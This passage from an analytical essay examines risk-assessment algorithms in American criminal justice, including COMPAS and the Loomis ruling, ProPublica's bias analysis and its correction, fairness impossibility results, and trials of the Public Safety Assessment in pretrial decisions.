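The main point still in dispute is whether an agency can state its goals in advance. Johnson and Zhang see it as an advantage of algorithms that policymakers must name an explicit target. Narayanan praises their analysis but calls this requirement an "Achilles' heel". He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how they weigh competing values only by choosing between actual policies. An official may be able to choose between two bail policies without being able to say how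 much freedom should be given up for a given gain in safety. If Lindblom is right, officials who must set a target first may choose whatever is easiest to measure, or leave the decision to the engineers.

Narayanan therefore favours combining categories with predictions and letting officials revise their goals as they see what a model would do. Liu and colleagues, who include Zhang and the four researchers who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, likewise study how to connect predictions with interventions. It is harder to say whether a combined system would be worth its cost, because it needs people to oversee it and hear appeals, and Narayanan has seen few attempts to measure what they cost.

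## COMPAS: sentencing and the recidivism score

A state supreme court, a team of journalists and many statisticians have examined COMPAS, so it is a good case for finding out how much of the objection to predictive optimisation would remain if the predictions contained no errors. Northpointe, which later became equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Judges began to see its scores at sentencing only after that.

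### From 137 questions to three scores

The scores come from 137 questions. According to ProPublica, an American news organisation, defendants answer some and criminal records supply the rest. Northpointe has said its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but treats the calculation as a trade secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a ruling on the use of COMPAS at sentencing, describes a report with a needs assessment and a risk assessment. The needs assessment covers matters such as housing, employment and substance abuse. The risk assessment is a bar chart with separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A score ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending.

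According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the risk scores rest largely on static factors, which a person can't change, such as past arrests, and less on dynamic factors, which can change, such as drug use or having criminal friends. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

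### Three complaints about a sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the other charges into account. The report prepared for sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three of its risk measures. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

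The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences came to six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that using the score had denied him due process in three ways.

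Defendants have a right to accurate information at sentencing, and Loomis's first complaint was that he couldn't test a score whose formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 answers listed in his report, including one that recorded twelve earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. It added that the judge had seen the same document as Loomis. This answers only part of the complaint, because a defendant who sees the answers can correct a miscounted arrest but can't show that the formula gives arrests too much weight. Giving the judge the same document hardly helps, since the judge couldn't assess the weights either. The research on accuracy was mixed. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 study there found that the general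 scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 and the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population.

Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence, and that a score derived from other people's behaviour could not give him one. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence. But it held that a score considered alongside other factors gives the judge fuller information about the defendant, and it expected judges to disregard scores that didn't fit the defendant. Corrections staff already had similar instructions, and the department predicted that they would disagree with the tool in about one case in ten.

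The third complaint concerned gender, and the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Loomis believed that being male raised his score. The state said that the tool only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that either use was acceptable, because men and women reoffend at different rates and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. Loomis cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down different drinking ages for men and women despite statistics supporting them. The Wisconsin court noted that the 1976 case was decided on equal protection grounds, which Loomis had not argued, and that he had not shown that his judge relied on gender.

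The court's ruling on gender matters most for legitimacy. A Wisconsin judge may not add a year to a sentence because the defendant is a man, but the court allowed the recidivism score to take gender into account because doing so "promotes accuracy". It thus treated predictive accuracy as a justification for using a trait that the judge could not use openly. Critics of predictive optimisation deny that accuracy can justify this.

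### What the court allowed and what it required

All seven justices upheld the sentence. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes a score must now warn the judge that:

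- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate members of minorities as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular monitoring as populations change.
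- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers, yet had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining the tool.

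The distinction between considering a score and relying on it is hard to apply. The judge who sentenced Loomis said later that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. But there is little reason to show a judge a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score decides a close case, the judge has relied on it. The same difficulty arises when judges use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which the court expressly approved. An offender who is imprisoned with a score of 9 but would have avoided prison with a score of 2 is there because of the score.

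*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by COMPAS's developer, equivant, presents the ruling as approval for continued use in sentencing, while *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' rights. The warnings give judges reasons to doubt a score but no guidance on how far to discount it, and a judge who can't see the formula has no way to work that out.

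### Broward County

Seven weeks before the ruling, ProPublica had published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation that opened with two people arrested in Florida for thefts of about 80 dollars each. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with juvenile misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and received a score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, was given a 3 after shoplifting tools. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

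Two cases prove little, but ProPublica's journalists also analysed data, using methods described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward County sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in about 4 per cent of a sample they checked. They counted any new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years as reoffending, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for failing to appear in court. In their main comparison, of 7,214 people, they classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

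Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did have a new arrest, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants low risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rate was still higher for Black defendants, at 16 per cent against 5 per cent for white defendants. After a statistical adjustment for age, sex, criminal record and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

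Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. The company instead measured what share of defendants with a given label had a new arrest, and found similar rates for both groups. ProPublica's own tables show that 63 per cent of Black defendants rated higher risk had a new arrest, compared with 59 per cent of white defendants with the same rating. Three other critics, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, found that the scores were also calibrated, so that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of a new arrest in each group.

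ProPublica's data contained a mistake that neither side noticed. People were counted as not reoffending only if they had been at liberty for a full two years, but ProPublica forgot to apply the matching cut-off date to people who did reoffend, and so included 998 too many of them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) removed them, and the share of people with a new arrest within two years fell from 45 to 36 per cent.

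| | Black defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's best-known finding still holds, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the mistake did not affect them. The correction weakens Northpointe's case more, because although the label still means something similar for both groups, about half of the people who received it had no new arrest.

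Broward County used the scores mainly to decide on release before trial, so the data provide no direct evidence about sentencing. A high score may also have contributed to some of the arrests that make it look correct. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* mentions work by Bo Cowgill, who found that bail decisions in the county shifted at the boundaries between score categories and that longer detention in turn affected reoffending.

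### Why both sides could be right

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that the two findings can both be true. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose high-risk label implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups will wrongly flag people, or wrongly clear them, at different rates in each. Two other research teams reached similar results around the same time.

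Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second will have a new arrest. In both groups, the tool misses 40 per cent of the people who will have a new arrest, and 60 per cent of those it labels high risk will have one. In the first group, it correctly labels 300 people high risk. They are 60 per cent of everyone it labels high risk, so it also wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people who will have no new arrest, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, it labels 180 people correctly and 120 wrongly, but the 120 come from 700 people who will have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is about 17 per cent.

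The same steps give the general rule. Let $p$ be the base rate, FNR the miss rate, and PPV the precision, meaning the share of people labelled high risk who have the outcome. Among $N$ people the tool correctly labels $pN(1-\text{FNR})$. For each correct label there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

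If the two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different $p$, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool's high-risk labels are all correct or all wrong.

A developer can choose which inequality to accept, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants in Broward who were later rearrested if it were to give Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants and keep precision equal. The alternative is to set a different cut-off for each race, so that two people with the same score can get different labels. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal precision may sometimes be better.

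The equation shows that there must be a gap but doesn't determine its size. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes legal research on "model multiplicity", the finding that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. These models can make mistakes about different people, so a developer who finds one accurate model can't assume that its racial gap is unavoidable.

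If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average time it adds for people who would have had no new arrest differs between the groups by that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. On the Broward figures, a label that added a year would add about two and a half months more, on average, to the sentences of such Black defendants than to those of their white counterparts. Chouldechova points out that this reasoning assumes the label leads to a penalty. If it leads to help, the higher-scoring group receives more of it.

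### What the arithmetic leaves open

The result weakens the common criticism that unequal false positive rates prove a tool is badly made or its makers are prejudiced, because the equation applies to anyone who sorts people into two categories and makes some errors, including a judge who uses no software. It also gives the tool's defenders little support. Equal precision shows that the label carries similar information about each group, but it doesn't settle whether a court should act on that information.

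It also assumes that the measured base rates reflect actual offending. COMPAS predicts arrests rather than crimes, and Chouldechova notes that police had cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in recent national figures. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and even a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce that part.

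Whether a COMPAS score means the same thing for people of different races can depend on how long they are followed. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) tracked the Broward defendants over time and compared people of different races within the same risk category. At first they found no difference in new arrests. After about nine months a difference appeared among people rated low risk, and it persisted when they compared people with identical scores. They suggest that housing, work and social support may explain it, although their data can't show this. Researchers could therefore have judged the scores fair after six months but not after two years.

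Somebody therefore has to decide which errors matter more, what period to measure, and whether arrests are a good enough stand-in for crime. These are political choices, and for COMPAS a private company made most of them. That supports the objection about who holds power, which Lazar raised against this tool. The fairness dispute does not cover Loomis's complaints, because he would still have received a secret score derived from other people's behaviour even if Black and white defendants had identical base rates and error rates.

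### Strangers on the internet and a formula with two inputs

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted better than people with no training. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses their data, they took 1,000 Broward case files and recruited 400 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions and guessed whether the defendant would be arrested again within two years. Another set of participants also saw the defendant's race. The amateurs did about as well as COMPAS, as did a simple formula that used only age and the number of previous crimes.

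Later experiments qualified the first of these findings. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But the original participants had learned after every guess whether it was right, which judges rarely do. Without that feedback, people did much worse than the algorithms. They also did worse when they had more information about each defendant, and in three other datasets. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, likewise concludes that the amateurs probably did well only because of the feedback.

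The finding about the simple formula has held up better. Justice Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. A short, open formula seems to predict about as well as a secret one, and a defendant could challenge it. A court might tolerate the secrecy if the secret formula predicted much better.

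COMPAS is only modestly accurate. With ProPublica's cut-off, it classified 66 per cent of people correctly in the corrected Broward data, while rating everyone low risk would have been correct for 64 per cent. This comparison slightly understates the score's usefulness because it ignores the value of ranking people. Those with high scores had new arrests at about 3.5 times the rate of those with low scores. But a judge who takes "high risk" to mean that a defendant will reoffend will very often be wrong.

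### Sentencing people for what others did

The objections specific to punishment would remain even if the scores were more accurate. The law professor Sonja Starr argues that if a tool counts gender, a man will always score higher than an otherwise identical woman, because other men have reoffended more. The same holds for being young or unemployed. The defendant receives a longer sentence partly because of what other people with the same characteristics did.

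The objection to using group data is too broad, because it would also rule out ordinary human judgments. A judge who thinks that defendants with long records tend to reoffend is generalising from other people, as is a doctor who gives a prognosis. The court's warning that scores identify only high-risk groups has the same weakness, since any estimate of one person's risk is based on similar cases.

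A better version of the objection concerns which facts a court may generalise from. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”* (2025), draws on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who holds that treating people as individuals means respecting them as authors of their own lives. On this view, decision-makers may use statistics if they give proper weight to what a person has chosen and leave room for the person to choose differently in future. A court then has more reason to count past crimes than age or joblessness, although the person has usually already served a sentence for those crimes. Starr's position is compatible with some of this, since she accepts that risk prediction will remain part of sentencing and objects above all to demographic and socioeconomic inputs.

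The philosopher Renée Jorgensen is more permissive. She thinks the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. In her view, predictions can be compatible with this right if they use factors within a person's control, if the public can see and criticise those factors, and if people get enough in return for any extra burden. Sabera answers that control is hard to establish. COMPAS includes questions about a person's associates and how often they feel discouraged, and someone from a poor district with failing schools will probably have more friends with arrest records. But COMPAS also does badly on Jorgensen's conditions, because it uses age, which nobody controls, and the public can't see the weights. Both philosophers would have reason to reject the score that Loomis received, though only Sabera would reject a transparent score based on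 conduct alone.

### A treatment tool in a sentencing court

*Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) objects that judges use risk tools at sentencing, although developers built them to help prison and probation staff rehabilitate people who had already been sentenced. The manual for another popular instrument, the Level of Service Inventory, expressly says it is not for establishing "the just penalty". The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the developer of COMPAS also said he had not designed it for sentencing. Collins compares the practice to prescribing a drug for a condition regulators never approved it for. By her account, more than twenty American jurisdictions had adopted the practice, and the American Law Institute endorsed it in its influential model code in 2017.

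The same facts can lead to opposite decisions in probation and sentencing. A probation officer who learns that an offender has no job and little schooling can arrange training, while a judge who sees those facts as part of a high score has a reason to choose prison. A tool that counts any new arrest can also give a high score to someone likely to commit only petty offences. This matters little when an officer is planning supervision, but it may lead a judge to imprison someone who is no danger to anyone. Collins concludes that a reform meant to reduce imprisonment could increase it.

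A developer could answer the complaint about design by building a tool for sentencing and testing it on people awaiting sentence. This would probably improve the predictions, but it would not show that predicted crimes are a proper ground for punishment. Bernard Harcourt, whom Collins cites, argued in 2007 that prediction instruments came out of sociology and criminology and had no connection to any theory of just punishment.

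Under negative retributivism, a widely held theory, a person may never be punished more than they deserve for what they have done. The theory is called negative because it limits punishment without requiring it. A crime that someone has not committed can't add to what they deserve, however likely it is. The Wisconsin Supreme Court came close to saying this when it called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. Sabera holds to the principle even when the predicted crime is terrible, because the person can still decide against it. Someone who puts more weight on the victims of a preventable crime will find that hard to accept. The argument applies only to punishment. Collins leaves detention before trial out of her case because American law does not class it as punishment.

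### Judges already predict

Supporters of the tools reply that judges already consider risk, so giving them risk scores "would hardly represent a sea change", as Jordan Hyatt and co-authors wrote in 2011. Loomis's case supports this, since the judge had concluded from the record alone that Loomis was unlikely to succeed on supervision. Without the score, the judge would have made the same prediction with no statistics to check it against. Chouldechova also cites a large literature in which statistical instruments tend to outperform professionals' unaided judgement, and *Man and machine* describes research in which judges were too ready to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and too strict with low-risk people facing serious charges.

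The reply answers people who object to the score while accepting a judge's intuition, but not those who think neither should lengthen a sentence. Its appeal to openness is also weak in the case of COMPAS, because Northpointe discloses the weights to no one. A published checklist would be more open than a judge's intuition.

A more promising answer is to have the seriousness of the crime fix a range of deserved sentences and let the judge use risk only to choose within it. Nobody would then serve more than they deserved. Pennsylvania and Virginia have roughly similar laws, which allow risk instruments in sentencing as long as the sentence stays within the accepted guidelines. A stricter variant would use scores only to shorten sentences, so a high score would leave the deserved sentence unchanged.

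The protection this gives depends on how wide the range is. Loomis faced a maximum of seventeen and a half years, and his judge ruled out probation. If everything between the two counts as deserved, the limit excludes almost nothing and the prediction can largely determine the sentence. The stricter variant requires the court to fix the deserved sentence before anyone looks at the score. Otherwise, judges or legislators can raise the starting point and call the old sentence a discount. Even then, it would give two equally guilty people different sentences, perhaps because one is 19 and the other 45. Anyone who thinks that equal guilt calls for equal punishment must reject that difference, although it is consistent with the view that desert sets only a ceiling.

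## The Public Safety Assessment: release or detention before trial

Soon after an arrest, an American court decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The defendant has not been convicted, so punishment can't be the reason for jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a consensus that courts should avoid detention before trial unless release is risky enough. Judges mostly weigh the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk that the defendant will commit a new crime before the case ends. New York law has required judges to consider only the first.

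The objection to punishing people for predicted crimes is much weaker before trial, because the law calls for the judge to make a forecast. If prediction can justify decisions about liberty anywhere in criminal justice, it should be able to justify them here.

### Money bail and the hope of replacing it

Courts have traditionally managed both risks by demanding money. Defendants stay in jail unless they can pay, and those who pay get the money back if they turn up to court. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) reports that 12 per cent of the people in New Jersey's jails in 2012 were there only because they couldn't pay 2,500 dollars or less. More dangerous defendants went home if they had the money. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job or a home, and some defendants plead guilty to crimes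 they did not commit because a plea is the quickest way out.

Money bail also made it hard to see when a judge meant to detain someone. New Jersey's courts could not legally hold a defendant outright, except for certain high-level offences, so judges who wanted to detain someone set a high bail. Reformers wanted release to depend on risk rather than wealth. Low-risk defendants would go home without paying, and prosecutors who wanted to hold someone would have to ask for detention openly.

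The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a well-known risk assessment instrument for decisions about release or detention before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. More than 40 jurisdictions have adopted it, according to *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by MDRC, a research organisation that tests social programmes.

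### Nine facts and a recommendation

The PSA scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. Its developers worked out the weights from past cases and published them as whole-number points.

| Fact about the defendant | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | none | 2 |
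| Another charge pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | (counted above) | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | none | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Court dates missed in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Court date missed longer ago | 1 | none |
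| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | none | 2 |

The ninth fact, whether the current charge is violent, affects only the warning. A defendant can get up to 7 points for missing court and 13 for a new arrest, and a fixed scale converts each total into a score. A 21-year-old with another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one court date missed last year gets 4 points for missing court and 7 for a new arrest, which convert to scores of 4 and 5. The assessment doesn't use race or gender. A defence lawyer can recalculate the scores in the courtroom, which Eric Loomis's lawyers could not do with COMPAS.

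A second step turns the scores into advice. As *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains, local judges, prosecutors and public defenders choose together what to recommend for each combination of scores. In New Jersey, the possible recommendations are release without conditions, four levels of supervision, and no release. Charges such as murder almost always lead to a recommendation against release, whatever the scores.

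New Jersey's police also use the scores to decide whether to send an arrested person home with a court date or seek a warrant, which means jail until a first hearing. At the start of 2017, the state's attorney general advised officers that they could seek a warrant if either score was 4 or higher. In May, he lowered the threshold to 3. As a result, a person sent home in April could have been jailed in June with the same record. However, a public official made this change in published guidelines, rather than a vendor.

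### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors, makes the best-known case for prediction. They used records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013, and trained a model on each defendant's charge, criminal record and age. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released then missed court.

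Showing that the model would do better than judges overall is harder, because of the selective labels problem. Researchers can see whether defendants would miss court only if judges released them. Judges also chose whom to jail partly on things that no database records, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom. If judges are good at reading people, the defendants they jailed were more dangerous than their files indicate, and researchers will overestimate how well a model that would have released them would perform.

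Researchers can get around this problem because some judges are more lenient than others and, within a given courthouse and period, cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in every 100, of whom 18 miss court, and strict judges release 80, of whom 14 miss court. Suppose also that the model would jail the 10 it rates riskiest among the 90 released by the lenient judges. Those 10 were in fact free, so whether they missed court is on record. If 6 of them did, the model's policy also releases 80 people, but only 12 miss court, against 14 for the strict judges. Since the two groups of defendants were alike to begin with, the model's choice of whom to jail was better than the strict judges' choice.

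Kleinberg and his co-authors found that the model outperformed the stricter judges in this kind of comparison. Judges who jailed more people drew the additional detainees from across the range of predicted risk, rather than choosing the riskiest remaining defendants first.

The method works only for jailing more people than the lenient judges did. The headline results, a fall of up to 24.7 per cent in crime or 41.9 per cent in jailing, come from a fuller simulation that also releases people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to assume that these people would have had outcomes like those of released defendants with similar records. "Crime" in these figures is shorthand for the main outcome, failure to appear in court, which is the risk New York's law required judges to consider.

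Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang also found that, in one American court system, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who follow recommendations at different rates. They estimate that if the judges who seldom follow them did so more often, courts could release more people and narrow racial gaps without reducing public safety.

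These results make it hard to argue that judges need no help. But they describe what would happen if judges followed the model, and almost every court that uses scores lets judges ignore them.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA for every eligible case. The court commissioner, who holds the first hearing, received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail.

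Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's opening year. Commissioners saw the scores for one group of defendants but not for another of almost the same size, and they granted signature bonds to 705 people in each group. The study found only suggestive evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for high-risk men.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether the scores at least made decisions more accurate. This brings back the selective labels problem, and the randomisation offers a neat solution. Let $D = 1$ mean cash bail, and let $Y(0) = 1$ mean that the defendant would offend if released on a signature. The share of defendants who get bail unnecessarily is

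$$P(D=1, Y(0)=0) = P(Y(0)=0) - P(D=0, Y(0)=0).$$

The last term is the share of defendants who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, which the researchers can count. Nobody knows $P(Y(0)=0)$, the share who would stay out of trouble if everyone got a signature bond. But random assignment makes that share the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one half's error rate from the other's. They can therefore measure how much the scores changed the error rate without knowing the rate in either half.

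The scores did not significantly change it. Commissioners who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but still went against it in about a quarter of cases. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, because it recommended bail more readily than the commissioners did and would have led to more unnecessary bail orders. The researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for this comparison, since no court let the PSA decide alone. Within those limits, they preferred the commissioners' own decisions whenever an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as a mistaken release, and found no weighting that clearly favoured the PSA. They also gave the same nine facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was too harsh.

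Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and offered their results as an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. The scores changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. Across all defendants, however, 28 per cent were accused of a new offence when the commissioner saw the score and 27 per cent when the commissioner did not, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

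Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons, and call both guesses. One is that the scores separated people poorly, since defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants, who would misbehave on a signature bond but behave if they had to post bail. If that is right, even a perfect forecast would have helped very little.

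The trial was limited to one county. The same commissioners also decided cases with and without the printouts, so what they learned from the printouts may have influenced their decisions in the cases without one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reuses the Dane County data to simulate judges with various biases in how they respond to scores, and examines how much those biases change the measured effect.

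### Utah, where the judges were harsher

A second trial, in four Utah counties, covered 9,855 first arrests. Judges there decide from a file, without a hearing (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they choose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA.

Without the scores, the judges in Utah released 18 per cent of defendants without bail, although the PSA would have recommended release for 66 per cent. With the scores, they still released only 24 per cent. The published tables imply that about 16 per cent of defendants were rearrested within two years when judges had no score and about 17 per cent when they had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

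So the PSA's recommendations, based on the same nine facts, were harsher than the lenient commissioners' decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than the severe judges' decisions in Utah. Whether the PSA is lenient or harsh depends on the local court and on the recommendations local officials attach to each score. The Utah judges overrode most of the recommendations to release. A reform that depends on judges accepting a score may achieve little where judges are most reluctant to release people, which is where reformers most want it to work.

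### Kentucky, Mecklenburg County and New Jersey

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, at first using an earlier tool and later the PSA. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law. Judges substantially changed how they set bail, but releases rose only a little, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased. After allowing for different trends in different parts of the state, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention. Because the law applied everywhere in the state at once, her study has no randomised comparison, and other changes in Kentucky could explain part of what she found.

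Taking the decision away from judges had a much bigger effect. Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky programme that releases eligible low-level defendants automatically. She compared them with ineligible defendants in the same counties and found that their rate of release without money bail rose by 50 percentage points, more than tripling.

The most encouraging figures come from places that introduced the PSA as part of a larger reform. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina switched to it from another instrument in 2014, and MDRC compared the results with those it would have expected without the reforms. Courts required money bail less often and detained fewer people, and fewer defendants pleaded guilty. Missed court dates and new charges did not rise. But most of the change happened at a stage of each case before anyone had completed the defendant's PSA report. MDRC concludes that the scores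 could have had at most a small effect on the conditions judges set.

New Jersey's reform, which began in January 2017, was even larger. The state almost stopped using money bail, adopted the PSA, allowed detention without bail, set up a supervision programme, and set deadlines for prosecutors and courts. Anderson and colleagues found that defendants spent less time in jail in the month after arrest, and that more were released without conditions. Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains* reports that the number of people who spent ten days or more in jail fell by a third.

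It is hard to say how much of this the scores caused. The average wait for a first hearing fell from 5.7 days to 1.2, which alone would shorten many stays. According to Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?*, courts also ordered only 102 of 44,383 eligible defendants to post bail in 2018, and the racial make-up of the jails hardly changed. Enthusiasts sometimes credit the algorithm with more than the evidence supports. Liu and colleagues cite MDRC for a 67 per cent fall in pretrial incarceration, but Arnold Ventures' *The Facts on New Jersey Bail Reform* reports only a 20 per cent fall in the pretrial jail population between 2015 and 2022. The 67 per cent figure may come from misreading the fall of a third, which would leave 67 per cent of the original population.

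### What detention does later

Jail affects the person detained, whereas the umbrella in Kleinberg's example has no effect on the rain. Detention prevents most new crimes outside jail while it lasts. Afterwards, the loss of a job or home and the people met in jail may make the person more likely to commit crimes.

Researchers again measure these effects by comparing the defendants of lenient and strict judges. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang studied defendants whose release depended on which judge they happened to get. UNM Institute for Social Research's *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release* quotes their estimates. Release raised the chance of another arrest before the case ended by 13.4 percentage points, and lowered the chance of one afterwards by 15.0 points. Over the period they studied, detaining these defendants mostly delayed crime and prevented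 almost none overall.

In a 2017 study of misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson found that detained defendants were 25 per cent more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who were released. Over the next 18 months, the detained defendants also faced about 30 per cent more felony charges. These figures apply only to people accused of minor crimes. Detention may do more good when a defendant is very dangerous, though courts rarely need a score to decide to detain such defendants.

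This weakens the New York simulation, and better data on jailed defendants would not fix the problem. The simulation covers only the period before the case ends, so it includes the crimes that jail prevents but omits those it may cause later. It also treats the defendant's risk as fixed. *Triage Score* distinguishes people whom bail would keep out of trouble, people it would get into trouble, and people whose behaviour it would not change. A risk score can't separate these groups because it only estimates what happens after release.

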